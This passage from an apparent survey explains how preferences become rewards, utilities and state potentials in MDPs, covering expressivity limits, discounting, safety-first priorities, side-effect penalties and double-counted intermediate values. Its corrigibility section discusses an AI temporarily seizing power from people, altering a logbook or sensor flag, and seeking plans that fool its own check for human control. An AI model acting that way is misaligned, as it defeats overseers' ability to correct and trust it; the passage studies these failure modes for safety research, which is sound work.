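Roughly, this condition allows us to replace both the starting state and the path in part of a gamble, as long as the chances of each end state stay the same, without changing the person's preference. One consequence is that any two trajectories with the same start and end are equally good. The utility then has the form

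u(τ) = φ(end) − φ(start)

where φ, the potential, assigns one number to each state.

Path-obliviousness implies additivity, so each transition has a reward. We pick a starting state from which every other state can be reached, and define φ of a state as the total reward along a route to it from the starting state. The choice of route does not matter because all routes between the same two states have the same total. Similarly, the net climb on a walk depends only on where the walker starts and finishes.

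We can also go in the other direction and turn any potential into rewards, by giving each step the change in φ:

[φ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + [φ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … + [φ(sₙ) − φ(sₙ₋₁)] = φ(sₙ) − φ(s₀)

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum "telescopes" to the final value of φ minus the initial one. Suppose the sample robot starts in the storeroom, where φ is 0.3 because the sample is safe but undelivered. It moves to the corridor (0.2), goes back to the storeroom for its access card, returns to the corridor and reaches the laboratory (1). The rewards are −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and +0.8, which add up to 0.7, or 1 − 0.3, the same total as without the detour.

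For a fixed starting state, this total differs from the total with zero rewards before the end only by the constant φ(start), so both versions lead to the same policy. The zero-reward version requires identifying the last step, whereas the telescoping rewards give the right total wherever the process stops. Designers also use such differences to reward progress towards a goal, a method called potential-based shaping.

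This table shows how many numbers each form needs for ten states, two actions and runs of ten steps from a fixed start, assuming any action can lead to any state.

| Condition on preferences | What the person supplies | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility only | A utility for each trajectory | About 10 trillion |
| Memorylessness | A reward and a multiplier for each transition | 400 |
| Additivity | A reward for each transition | 200 |
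| Path-obliviousness | A potential for each state | 10 |

### What the end state records

A utility for bare end states is therefore a very restrictive special case of additive reward. Judging an outcome as a whole is more flexible than adding up rewards for individual steps only if the description of the outcome includes how it came about.

Suppose the end state of a gymnastics routine is just the gymnast's final position on the mat. An end-state utility then has to give the same score to a graceful routine and a clumsy one that finish in the same place. If the end state is a video of the whole routine, the utility can give any score to any routine. It could include a bonus for variety, which no fixed set of points for separate moves can represent. Such a utility is more general than additive reward, but it may need a separate number for every possible routine.

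Horvitz and Seiver's u(A,H,t) falls between these extremes. It depends on the treatment, the condition and the delay, so it can represent more preferences than a utility that depends only on the patient's final state of health. But it gives the same value to two patients who match on all three, even if their experiences along the way were very different.

Rewards become just as general if they can depend on the past too. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that for any utility u we can define the reward for a transition t after a history h as

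r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards telescope, so they sum to the utility of the whole history. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same identity to split any score for a complete sequence into increments, provided the state at each step identifies everything that came before it.

Whether rewards or end-state utilities can represent more preferences depends on what the state records. If it records the complete history, both can represent any preferences that have an expected utility. This is difficult in practice, because a person has to supply a huge number of values and, as Bowling and colleagues note, calculating the reward may require a complete memory of the past.

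### Why older theorems do not carry over

Debreu, and later Keeney and Raiffa, had long since found conditions under which the utility of a bundle of attributes is the sum of one term for each attribute. New theorems were still needed in 2022 because these results assume that every value of one attribute can be combined with every value of the others, as when a person choosing a car can consider any colour with any engine.

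Each transition in a trajectory has to start where the last one ended, so its parts can't be changed independently. If we change a robot's first move from "storeroom to corridor" to "storeroom to lift", we can't keep "corridor to laboratory" as its second move. The older proofs change one part while holding the rest fixed, and many of those changes would produce impossible trajectories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore needed stronger conditions that only involve replacing a section of a trajectory with another that fits.

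Koopmans studied sequences over time in 1960, and his stationarity condition, that a shared beginning should not affect the comparison of what follows, resembles memorylessness. However, Pitis notes that most work in this tradition assumes that outcomes are certain and was designed for streams of income or consumption. Some of it also assumes that people can evaluate any sequence, even an impossible one, such as a chess player making the same opening pawn move over and over.

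Pitis also questions whether trajectories are the right things to compare. If an agent took a serious risk and got away with it, it is unclear whether to judge the trajectory by what happened or by what could have happened. To avoid this problem, Pitis defines preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, which leave all the uncertainty unresolved. But hardly anyone can say how they feel about a complete policy, and Pitis accepts that such preferences are hard to express. Trajectories seem the better choice for an analyst who has to interview people, although some of the gambles in the additivity condition are also very artificial.

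Researchers also disagree about which kinds of chance the conditions should cover. If the conditions cover an agent's own random choices, independence implies that choosing randomly between two actions can never be better than both of them. Yet some reinforcement learning methods give agents a bonus for acting unpredictably. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to chance in the environment and to lotteries over fixed plans, so such a bonus can follow from the axioms instead of violating them.

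### Tasks that no reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether Markov rewards, which depend on the current transition and not on earlier history, can express every task a designer might have in mind. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

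Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state. Imagine a robot that serves a drink to one guest and then to another. The host wants one coffee and one tea, in either order. The state records which guest the robot is serving, but not what it served before. Let c₁ and t₁ be the rewards for giving the first guest coffee or tea, and c₂ and t₂ those for the second. Then

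(c₁ + t₂) + (t₁ + c₂) = (c₁ + c₂) + (t₁ + t₂)

The two acceptable results are on the left and the two unacceptable ones are on the right. Since both sides are equal, the acceptable results cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones. This is the same argument as the coin-flip test. Multipliers do not help either, because the host's preferences are not memoryless. The host prefers tea as the second drink after coffee and coffee after tea, so the robot needs to remember the first drink.

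In a DeepMind article with the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that has to go all the way around a grid, clockwise or anticlockwise. A clockwise move is right only if the robot was already going clockwise, and its position on the grid does not show which way it was going.

The limits also depend on how strictly we interpret a task. Suppose the host objects only to serving two teas. No rewards can make the other three results equally good and better than two teas. For those three to be equal, coffee and tea must have the same reward for each guest, so two teas score the same as everything else. But if the other three results only have to score higher than two teas, a reward of 1 for each coffee is enough. Two coffees then score 2, one coffee and one tea score 1 whoever gets the coffee, and two teas score 0.

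Abel and colleagues also include a less troubling example, in which the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two policies, because they produce the same events, but a designer seems to have little reason to separate them.

Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings, some sets had no suitable reward. Sets were less likely to have a suitable reward when their policies differed more from each other. Designers don't choose tasks at random, so these proportions are weak evidence about the tasks they actually set, but they show that the problem is not confined to contrived examples.

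A designer can efficiently check whether a reward can represent a particular task. Abel and colleagues' method calculates how often each relevant policy visits each state and takes each action, then uses linear programming to either find rewards that put the policies in the required order or establish that none exist. However, sometimes a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward works in all of them.

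### Rewarding one policy directly

One reply to these results is that a designer usually needs only one good policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a reward can always specify a single deterministic policy that depends on the current state. The reward is +1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes, and −1 otherwise.

This is correct, but it requires the designer to know the right action in every state, which is usually what the planner is supposed to find out. It also penalizes all mistakes equally, so a delivery robot loses as much for taking a slightly longer corridor as for dropping the sample down the stairs. This doesn't matter if the robot learns the policy perfectly, but if it makes occasional mistakes, the reward gives it no more reason to avoid serious ones than minor ones.

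Pitis proves a more useful result of the same kind. Let U\*(s,a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and acting in the best way afterwards, and let U\*(s′) be the utility of acting in the best way from the next state. For any fixed discount factor γ below 1, the reward

R(s,a) = U\*(s,a) − γ × (expected value of U\*(s′))

makes the best policy optimal and gives it the correct utility. It also gives the correct utility to a single wrong action followed by perfect behaviour, so a serious mistake costs more than a minor one. But it can still misrank policies that keep making mistakes. In the cliff example, this is how staying on the middle path comes out ahead of staying on the high path.

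### Discounting and delay

Additivity excludes discounting, which most reinforcement learning uses. Bowling and colleagues replace additivity with temporal γ-indifference, a condition that covers rewards with and without discounting. When γ is 1 and a coin flip will decide between two histories, A and B, the person must not care whether a transition t is added before A or before B, even if A is far better than B.

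With discounting, delaying the better history costs more, and unequal probabilities make up for the difference:

1/(1+γ) chance of t·A and γ/(1+γ) chance of B

must be exactly as good as

1/(1+γ) chance of t·B and γ/(1+γ) chance of A

Suppose A is worth 100, B is worth 0, t has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.5. The chances are then 2/3 and 1/3. The first gamble is worth 2/3 × (−1 + 0.5 × 100) + 1/3 × 0 = 32.7. The second is worth 2/3 × (−1 + 0.5 × 0) + 1/3 × 100, which is also 32.7.

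Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet this condition and the four standard ones exactly when

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for some reward r and a discount γ between 0 and 1, which can differ between transitions. To get the formula from the condition, let B be an empty history with utility 0 and multiply through by 1 + γ. The theorem also has a computer-checked version in the proof language Lean. If γ(t) is 1 everywhere, the condition is equivalent to additivity. If it can also exceed 1, it is essentially memorylessness.

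The same formula suggests how to find the rewards and discounts. The utility of a single transition is its reward, and comparing that with the utility of the same transition twice in a row gives its discount. If one day of a treatment has utility −10 and two days have utility −19, then γ is 19/10 − 1 = 0.9. Bowling and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that needs only comparisons between gambles on histories of at most two steps. It is an attractive alternative to asking about whole trajectories, but it assumes, without testing, that the person's preferences meet the conditions. It also can't find the discount for a transition whose utility is 0.

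Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling and colleagues conclude that it holds for Markov rewards exactly when goals meet the five conditions. They answer the objection that people are often irrational by distinguishing a person's goals from their behaviour in pursuing them. This may account for careless choices, but it is less convincing for the students in Bleichrodt and Filko's health experiment, most of whom departed from additivity when directly asked what they preferred.

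### Limits and absolute priorities

Some common objectives violate the standard conditions themselves. Suppose a courier company wants the fastest service that loses no more than 5% of samples on average. Plan A loses 5% and has a speed score of 5, while Plan B loses 8% and has a score of 9. The company prefers A because B loses too many samples.

Now suppose the company will use a very slow plan, with no losses and a score of 0, on half of all days. Using A on the other days gives losses of 2.5% and an average score of 2.5 overall, while using B gives 4% and 4.5. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers B. Mixing the same plan into both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained MDPs, which maximise one reward subject to limits on others, can violate both independence and continuity.

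Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that such cases are common. A single Markov reward cannot express most tasks of three types: tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

Absolute priorities are easier to accommodate. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) keeps independence but drops continuity. Hausner's 1954 theorem then implies that the utility of an outcome is a list of numbers compared in lexicographic order, so the second number matters only when the first is tied, and so on.

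Shakerinava and colleagues focus on a case with one disastrous outcome. Under their "Safety First" condition, a gamble with any chance of disaster is worse than every gamble with no such chance. A standard gamble with this disaster as its worst outcome would fail, because the person would refuse any risk of it and the interviewer would never find a point of indifference.

Two numbers, the probability of avoiding disaster and the ordinary utility, are then enough to rank plans. A plan with a 1% risk of disaster and a utility of 10 ranks above a plan with a 1.1% risk and a utility of 1,000. If both plans have a 1% risk, the one with the higher utility ranks higher.

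If memorylessness holds, the ordinary utility has a reward and a multiplier for each step, as before, but the reward is also multiplied by the probability that the rest of the process is safe, so a disaster wipes out everything the agent earned earlier. If an agent earns 10 points and then faces a 20% risk of disaster, the points count as 8.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that as long as the multipliers are below 1, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is best from every starting state. None of these properties is guaranteed in a constrained MDP, where the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. This is because constrained objectives violate independence as well as continuity.

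They acknowledge that objectives people would never trade off may be uncommon in practice. A more basic difficulty is that if nearly every action carries a slightly different risk of disaster, ties almost never happen, so the second number almost never matters. An agent would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk by one in a billion, which few designers would want.

In a known environment with a limited number of plans, a large penalty for disaster can have the same effect as giving absolute priority to avoiding it. For example, one plan might have a 1% risk of disaster and a score of 10, and another a 1.1% risk and a score of 1,000. If the score counts whether or not there is a disaster, the safer plan wins when the penalty is above 990,000 points. But the required penalty depends on which plans are available. If the riskier plan had a risk of 1.001%, the penalty would have to exceed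 99 million.

### What a reward means

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to words and preferences between policies to what the words mean. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged, just as rewording "Rex chased the cat" as "the cat was chased by Rex" leaves the event it describes unchanged.

Abel and Ho compare ways to state goals and list constrained, lexicographic and risk-sensitive objectives as more expressive than Markov reward. They also include average reward per step, but Bowling and colleagues' definition of Markov reward already covers it, so the ranking depends partly on the definition. Abel and Ho also overstate the 2021 result in their informal summary, where they write that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. The original theorem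 is only that some environments do. In an environment with a single state, a designer can always express the set by giving acceptable actions a reward of 1 and the others 0.

Two goals with the same meaning may differ in how easy they are to use. Abel and Ho give the example of "eat out less" and "cook at home more". Both lead to similar behaviour, but it is easier to start planning from a dish to cook than from a long list of restaurants to avoid. Similarly, an end-state utility and its telescoping rewards rank every policy identically, but a laboratory manager can easily explain why a delivered sample is worth 1 and would struggle to explain why a step into the corridor is worth −0.1.

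## Including the path, timing and risk in the description of the outcome

A robot that has delivered a sample to the laboratory may have arrived two hours late, drained its battery, knocked over a trolley and picked it up again, or driven through a ward the hospital had promised to keep free of robots. If the description of the end state includes only the sample's location, all of these deliveries have a utility of 1. This assumes path-obliviousness, so an analyst who cares about the differences has to include more in the description. Adding facts about the past is called state augmentation.

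### A clock, a total and a flag

The analyst can account for lateness by adding a clock to the state, which becomes a pair such as (corridor, minute 12). Every move advances the clock. A delivery by minute 20 can then have a utility of 1 and a later one 0.6. Backward induction over a fixed number of steps already calculates a separate value for each time, so the clock adds almost no computation.

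To account for battery use, the analyst includes the total charge used so far in the description of the robot's state. A move that uses 3 units of charge then takes the robot from (corridor, 10 used) to (lift, 13 used). The final utility can be any function of this total, including one that drops sharply when the battery is nearly empty.

A flag for a broken rule starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 when the robot enters the ward. It is still 1 after the robot has left and someone has cleaned the floor, so that run can have a lower utility even though the ward is back to its original state.

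Taken to its limit, this works for any utility u on finite trajectories. Let the state be the whole history so far, h, which ends in the ordinary state s. Then

P(h·a·s′ | h, a) = P(s′ | s, a)

U(h_T) = u(h_T)

The upper line gives an MDP with the same probabilities as the original process. The lower line is an end-state utility, because the last state, h_T, is the complete trajectory. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility as before.

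Tracking these details enlarges the state space. With 20 positions, a clock from 0 to 30, 11 levels of battery use and one flag, the robot has 20 × 31 × 11 × 2 = 13,640 states. Each additional yes-or-no flag doubles the number, so k flags multiply it by 2^k. With only 20 positions and ten flags, there are 20,480 states, and with thirty flags there are about 21 billion.

Some rules need more than a flag. Koenig, Muise and Sanner, in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, give the example of always serving a customer within five time units of a request. Planners commonly translate such a rule into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events occur, and add the automaton's state to the MDP's state. A countdown would be enough for a single customer.

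### Deadlines and partial success

Early planning programs mostly judged a plan only by whether its goal held when the plan finished. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, found this standard in 55 of 67 papers on planning algorithms from three conferences in the 1990s. When effects are uncertain, the natural extension is to maximise the probability that the goal holds at the end. Haddawy and Hanks show that this always agrees with maximising expected utility only if all successes share one utility and all failures share another.

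Suppose a delivery at noon is worth 1 and one at midnight is worth 0.5. A planner that maximised the probability of success would choose a 95% chance of delivery at midnight over a 90% chance of delivery at noon, even though the midnight option has a lower expected utility (0.475 compared with 0.90).

Haddawy and Hanks instead separate what a goal requires from when it requires it. In one example, a warehouse can receive up to ten tons of tomatoes an hour. Deliveries are equally useful at any time from 8 a.m. to noon, and then lose value steadily until midnight. The utility is

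U = Σ kᵢ u(aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the number of tons that arrive at time i and kᵢ is the weight for that time. The five hourly deliveries from 8 a.m. to noon each have a weight of 1/10. The later weights fall from 12/156 at 1 p.m. to 1/156 at midnight. If u is proportional to tonnage, a ton at 6 p.m. is worth about 45% as much as a ton at 10 a.m.

An analyst can find the weights with standard gambles, but Haddawy and Hanks warn that some of these gambles involve impossible outcomes. For instance, a single parcel cannot arrive again every hour. In that case, it is easier to ask directly about each possible arrival time, since there are only a few.

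The sum gives the wrong value if the warehouse needs only 100 tons. When ten tons arrive every hour from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., another delivery at 7 p.m. is worthless, but it would be valuable if nothing had come earlier. Haddawy and Hanks restore additivity by counting only the tons that do not take the total above 100. This count depends on the total delivered so far, so in an MDP their solution amounts to state augmentation.

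Partial success can be harder to describe than an amount such as tonnage. If a truck has to be loaded and fuelled by 7 a.m., doing only one may be useless, so the two conditions have to form a single goal. If a block should stand on a red object, standing on an object of another colour might still be worth 0.7 of full success.

Haddawy and Hanks also cover maintenance goals, such as keeping a room between 65 and 75 degrees from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. The utility function has a term for each stretch of time, and the term depends on the temperature and the length of the stretch. One 30-minute failure can therefore be worse than thirty failures of a minute each, which is probably right if the room contains vaccines. To plan with this utility function, a planner has to include the length of the current failure in the state.

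### Goals that may be out of reach

A planner also has to weigh lateness and cost against the chance of failing altogether. A robot may reach a dead end, which *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) defines as a state from which no policy can reach the goal. If dead ends are unavoidable, the expected cost of reaching the goal is not well defined, because some runs never reach it. One response is to maximise the probability of success and use cost only to break ties.

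Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, illustrate the consequences with a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. The person can walk 10,000 metres upstream to a bridge, or walk any shorter distance and swim. Each attempt to swim a metre forward succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the current carries the swimmer a metre downstream.

Only the bridge is completely safe, so a planner that ranks probability strictly above cost always chooses it. But if the river is ten metres wide, someone who sets off 30 metres above the waterfall has only about 3 chances in 100 trillion of going over. The planner would still have this person walk the other 9,970 metres to the bridge. Freire and Delgado prove that such a planner can accept an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability.

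A designer could instead charge a fixed penalty for giving up but, as with a penalty for disaster, the size needed to put success first depends on the problem. Freire and Delgado propose a utility with two parts:

U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal

U = u(C) if it does not

Here C is the total cost, u falls as C rises but stays between fixed limits, and K is a bonus for success. If K is larger than the range of u, every successful run is better than every failed one, regardless of their total costs.

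The planner can still choose a policy that is less likely to succeed than another, but the bonus limits how much safety the planner will give up to save money. Suppose u ranges from 0 to 1 and one policy is certain to succeed. A cheaper policy can beat it only if its probability of success is above K/(K + 1), which is 0.90 when K is 9 and 0.99 when K is 99.

In another of Freire and Delgado's examples, a policy that costs 1,000 succeeds with probability 0.90, and one that costs 1 succeeds with probability 0.89. If K is above 89, the safer policy is better, even if its cost rises further. With a smaller K, which policy is better depends on u. If u(C) = e^(−0.001C) and the cost of failure is so high that u is practically 0, the lower-cost policy is better for any K below about 56.

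A drawback of the fixed limits on u is that further increases in cost must eventually stop mattering. Freire and Delgado's experiments use u(C) = e^(−0.1C), so the utility is about 0.00005 at a cost of 100 and practically 0 at a cost of 200. An agent with this utility would be almost indifferent between the two costs.

Because u is curved, the best action can depend on the cost so far, C, so the state has to include C. The reward for a step with cost c is then u(C + c) − u(C), and the reward for reaching the goal is K. These rewards sum to u(total cost) − u(0) + K, which an ordinary MDP solver can maximise.

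### When a robot should take chances

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, imagine designing a robot for a contest in which the fastest to find a coffee pot wins and second place is no better than last. The robot is probably a little slower than its rivals. Suppose the best rival will take 10 minutes. A cautious plan always takes 11 minutes, and a risky one takes 7 or 17 with equal probability. The cautious plan is faster on average (11 minutes versus 12), but it never wins, while the risky plan wins half the time.

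To produce this attitude to risk, the planner has to apply the utility to the total cost rather than to the cost of each step, because u(c₁ + c₂) generally differs from u(c₁) + u(c₂) unless u is a straight line. Past spending then affects later choices.

Koenig and Simmons demonstrate this with the utility −√C, where C is the cost. Option A costs 0.48 for certain, and option B costs 0.10 or 1.00 with equal probability.

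| Already spent | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.762 | −0.748 | B |
| 1.00 | −1.217 | −1.232 | A |

The options and their probabilities are the same in both rows. This utility makes the robot less willing to gamble as its costs mount.

An exponential utility avoids the problem. If u(C) = e^(−λC), with λ above 0, and X is the cost still to come, then

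E[e^(−λ(C + X))] = e^(−λC) × E[e^(−λX)]

A step that costs c multiplies the expected utility of every option by the same positive number, e^(−λc), so past cost cannot change which option is best. These preferences are therefore memoryless. With λ = 1 and nothing spent, B has an expected utility of 0.636 and A has 0.619. After a cost of 1, both fall to 37% of those values, and B is still better.

This version is risk-seeking, while the utility −e^(λC) is risk-averse and also requires no record of past cost. According to Koenig and colleagues, exponential functions are the only curved utilities that don't require this record. However, they cannot represent a deadline or the common tendency to become less cautious as wealth grows.

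If the designer knew that the best rival would take exactly 10 minutes, the contest would have a deadline, and the planner would need to track elapsed time. Koenig and Simmons suggest making the planner risk-seeking when the designer knows too little about the rivals to assign a utility to each finishing time.

An exponential utility turns a sum of costs into a product. Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*, study MDPs in which the rewards multiply, as with the growth of an investment. Replacing the product with a sum of logarithms can change the best policy. In one of their examples, an action multiplies the total by 4 for certain. Another doubles it once, then has a 2/5 chance of doubling it again after each doubling. The second action has a higher expected product than the first (6 compared with 4) but a lower expected logarithm to base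 2 (5/3 compared with 2).

Averages can also be misleading when changes multiply over time. Baier and colleagues describe a plant population that grows by 30% in good years and shrinks by 25% in bad ones. Good and bad years are equally likely. The expected population grows by 2.5% a year because a few very lucky runs raise the average, but the population is certain to dwindle towards zero in the long run.

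### How much of the past to keep

For other utilities of a total, the planner needs to know the running total. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, use a "stock", which is the rewards so far plus a starting amount that the designer can choose. Their method calculates the whole probability distribution of the final total, not only its average, so the designer can ask for a total close to a target, the best chance of passing a threshold or the best average over the worst outcomes. They trained a single agent to finish games of the video game Pong with different scores on request by changing the starting stock.

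Telescoping rewards like Freire and Delgado's can represent any utility of the total if there is no discounting and the rewards have finite averages. With discounting, they can represent only utilities of certain shapes.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest memory that a person's preferences require. Two histories can share one entry in memory if they end in the same physical state, the person considers them equally good whatever plan follows, and this remains true after any next step they share. If the hospital cares only whether the robot has ever entered the ward, the same flag can record this whether the robot entered three times or five.

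This saves the analyst from guessing what to record, but applying it requires the judgments about complete histories that the analyst hoped to avoid. It can also keep more detail than a planner needs. If a person considers the cheaper of two runs better, the runs' histories stay separate, even under an exponential utility, where the cost difference never affects a decision.

### Side effects

All these methods depend on someone knowing what to record. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) addresses damage that the designer did not think to mention. If a robot's task is to carry a box across a room, its reward may not account for a vase in its path. Designers usually add penalties as they notice problems, but this does not address the problems they fail to foresee.

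Krakovna and colleagues give the robot a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable:

bonus(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, Vᵢ(s) is the value of state s for completing it, and β sets the importance of future tasks. D(s) is 1 in the last state and 1 − γ in earlier ones, because 1 − γ is treated as the chance that the current task stops at each step.

*Be Considerate* (2021) points out that the formula simplifies when γ is 1. Only the last state then earns a bonus, so the formula is an end-state utility that includes what the robot could still do afterwards. This resembles Horvitz and Seiver's advice to judge a patient's condition by the future it leads to.

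An older approach rewards the robot for being able to return to its starting state. But some tasks are irreversible, such as making an omelette. Once the robot has broken an egg, it has already lost that reward, so it loses nothing more by setting the kitchen on fire.

The bonus for future tasks can encourage the robot to interfere with people. In a conveyor-belt restaurant, a customer who eats a dish of sushi makes every future task involving that dish impossible, so the robot has a reason to take the dish away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the robot's effects with a baseline, such as doing nothing, so that the robot loses no bonus for tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

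They tested these ideas in small grid worlds. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per run.

| Extra reward | Sushi moved | Vase broken | Box stuck | Side effects in a two-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with values estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

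The last row matters most for larger problems. In a three-box puzzle, the exact method ran out of memory. The neural network version averaged 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 for a robot without the bonus.

The baseline has to start at the beginning of the task. Suppose the robot opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. If the baseline restarts at every step, once the door is open the vase would break by default, so the robot has no reason to prevent it.

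Krakovna and colleagues treat every possible goal state as an equally likely future task. Breaking a vase rules out every goal that includes an intact vase, which might be half the total, but crushing a paper cup could rule out just as many. They suggest learning the likely tasks from people, which would again depend partly on human judgment. The bonus also doesn't discourage actions that leave no trace. A robot that picks a lock, crosses a private office and locks the door behind it leaves all later tasks as easy as before.

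### Remaining in control

In *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes (2021) distinguishes preferences over future states from other preferences, using the example of human control over a powerful AI system. A system with a preference for people to end up in control could take power from them now and return it much later. Doing so would violate a preference for people to remain in control, because that preference also covers everything that happens in between.

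A corrigible system lets people switch it off or change its goals, and it neither disables the off switch nor presses it itself. In a post about such systems, Byrnes proposes that they score each plan both on its results and on whether people remain in control throughout.

A commenter objected that states contain records, so if a logbook lists every event as it happens, a preference about the past can become a preference about the logbook's final contents. Byrnes replied with two extreme cases. If the system can alter the logbook, it will. If the logbook is perfect and tamper-proof, the preference is really about the history, and the logbook is just a way of implementing it.

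The same problem affects clocks, totals and flags. They are correct by definition in a planner's model, but in a real machine they are numbers in memory or readings from a sensor. A flag that records whether the robot has entered the ward protects patients only if the robot cannot reset it or cover the sensor that triggers it.

Byrnes cites Rohin Shah's observation that any behaviour is optimal for some utility function over histories. Knowing only that a system has such a utility function therefore doesn't help us predict its behaviour. We also need to know which function it has.

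That specification is the hard part of the proposal. The commenter expected a capable planner to look for plans that fool whatever part of it recognises human control. Byrnes answered that the system would judge plans by its own understanding of control, much as someone who wants to save the rainforest would refuse a machine that merely made them believe they had saved it. This is a reasonable answer to deliberate self-deception, but the system's understanding could still differ from ours. Byrnes accepts that we don't yet know how a system should learn the concept or what it should do in strange situations where the concept breaks down.

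### A richer outcome, a penalty or a constraint

Suppose a robot delivers the sample with probability 0.95 if it goes through the ward and 0.80 if it goes around, but the hospital wants it to stay out of the ward. The hospital could include the route in the description of the outcome, penalize entry or forbid it.

With a flag in the end state, the hospital can rate four outcomes separately. A delivery is worth 1 if the robot stayed out and 0.8 if it entered. A lost sample is worth 0 if the robot stayed out and −0.5 if it entered, since the hospital finds it harder to excuse an intrusion that achieved nothing. The ward route is then worth 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.735, so the robot goes around. However, once the robot has entered, it has no reason under this scheme to avoid entering again. A counter would fix this but require more states.

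A penalty of 0.2 for each entry into the ward also discourages repeat entries. The penalty needs no flag, because entering the ward is a single transition. The ward route is worth 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, so the robot again goes around the ward. However, the penalty cannot depend on whether the sample arrives. It also would not work for a promise that the hospital makes only to some patients, unless the state records the promise.

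The hospital also has to set the penalty correctly, since with any penalty below 0.15 the robot would go through the ward. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a review by Knox and colleagues of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Even under the most risk-averse function, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the reviewers estimated that drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers do.

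A hard constraint needs no such number because the designer removes the action from the robot's options, just as a chess program excludes illegal moves. This works well when the designer can list the forbidden actions and each action's effects are certain. But if someone might accidentally push the robot into the ward whichever route it takes, a ban on even the smallest chance of entry rules out every plan and leaves the robot no basis for choosing between them.

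Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that an objective of this kind, which scores a plan 1 if it has no chance of a violation and 0 otherwise, is not an expected utility. An expected utility would put a coin flip between a safe plan and an unsafe one halfway between the two, but this objective scores it 0, the same as the unsafe plan. Their method can still optimise the objective when there is no discounting and the number of steps is limited.

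They also suggest a softer version for limits on a total, such as battery use, which minimises the expected amount by which the total exceeds the limit. This expected excess is zero exactly when the total is certain to stay within the limit. If no plan can guarantee that, the planner can still compare plans by their expected excess.

A constraint also allows no exceptions. If building work reduces the chance of delivery on the long route to 0.10, the robot would go through the ward under a penalty of 0.2 but not under a ban. The hospital might welcome this exception if the rule is meant to keep the floor clean, but probably not if it has promised the patients privacy.

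## When the value of an intermediate state is treated as a reward

When a surgeon directly rates the outcome of a patient leaving intensive care with damaged kidneys, the rating already includes everything that may follow. An analyst can safely use it as the value of a final state in a model. But if the analyst enters it as a reward partway through and the process continues, the planner counts the later outcomes twice, once in the rating and again when they occur.

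### Counting a future twice

In the earlier hospital example, this patient's prospects were worth 0.825 on average. Suppose the model gives a reward of 0.825 when the patient leaves intensive care, then adds the utility of the final outcome, which may be recovery, dialysis or a transplant. The expected total is 0.825 + 0.825 = 1.65. A patient who recovers completely without kidney damage never passes through that state and scores 1. The planner would therefore prefer a treatment that damages the kidneys to one that cures the patient.

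The error grows if the process can stay in the state. If each step is one day and earns the same reward, ten days with damaged kidneys would earn 8.25, and the planner would be rewarded for putting off the transplant.

Each number is a sensible answer to the question the surgeon heard, and the only mistake is adding them. The same mistake is easy to make with smaller numbers. For example, a designer who wants a robot to reach a distant goal may add a modest bonus for getting halfway, assuming that the bonus can only push the robot toward the goal.

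### A small bonus and the worst policy

That assumption can fail badly, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy showed in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). They distinguish terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are means to something else. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or just want to be healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

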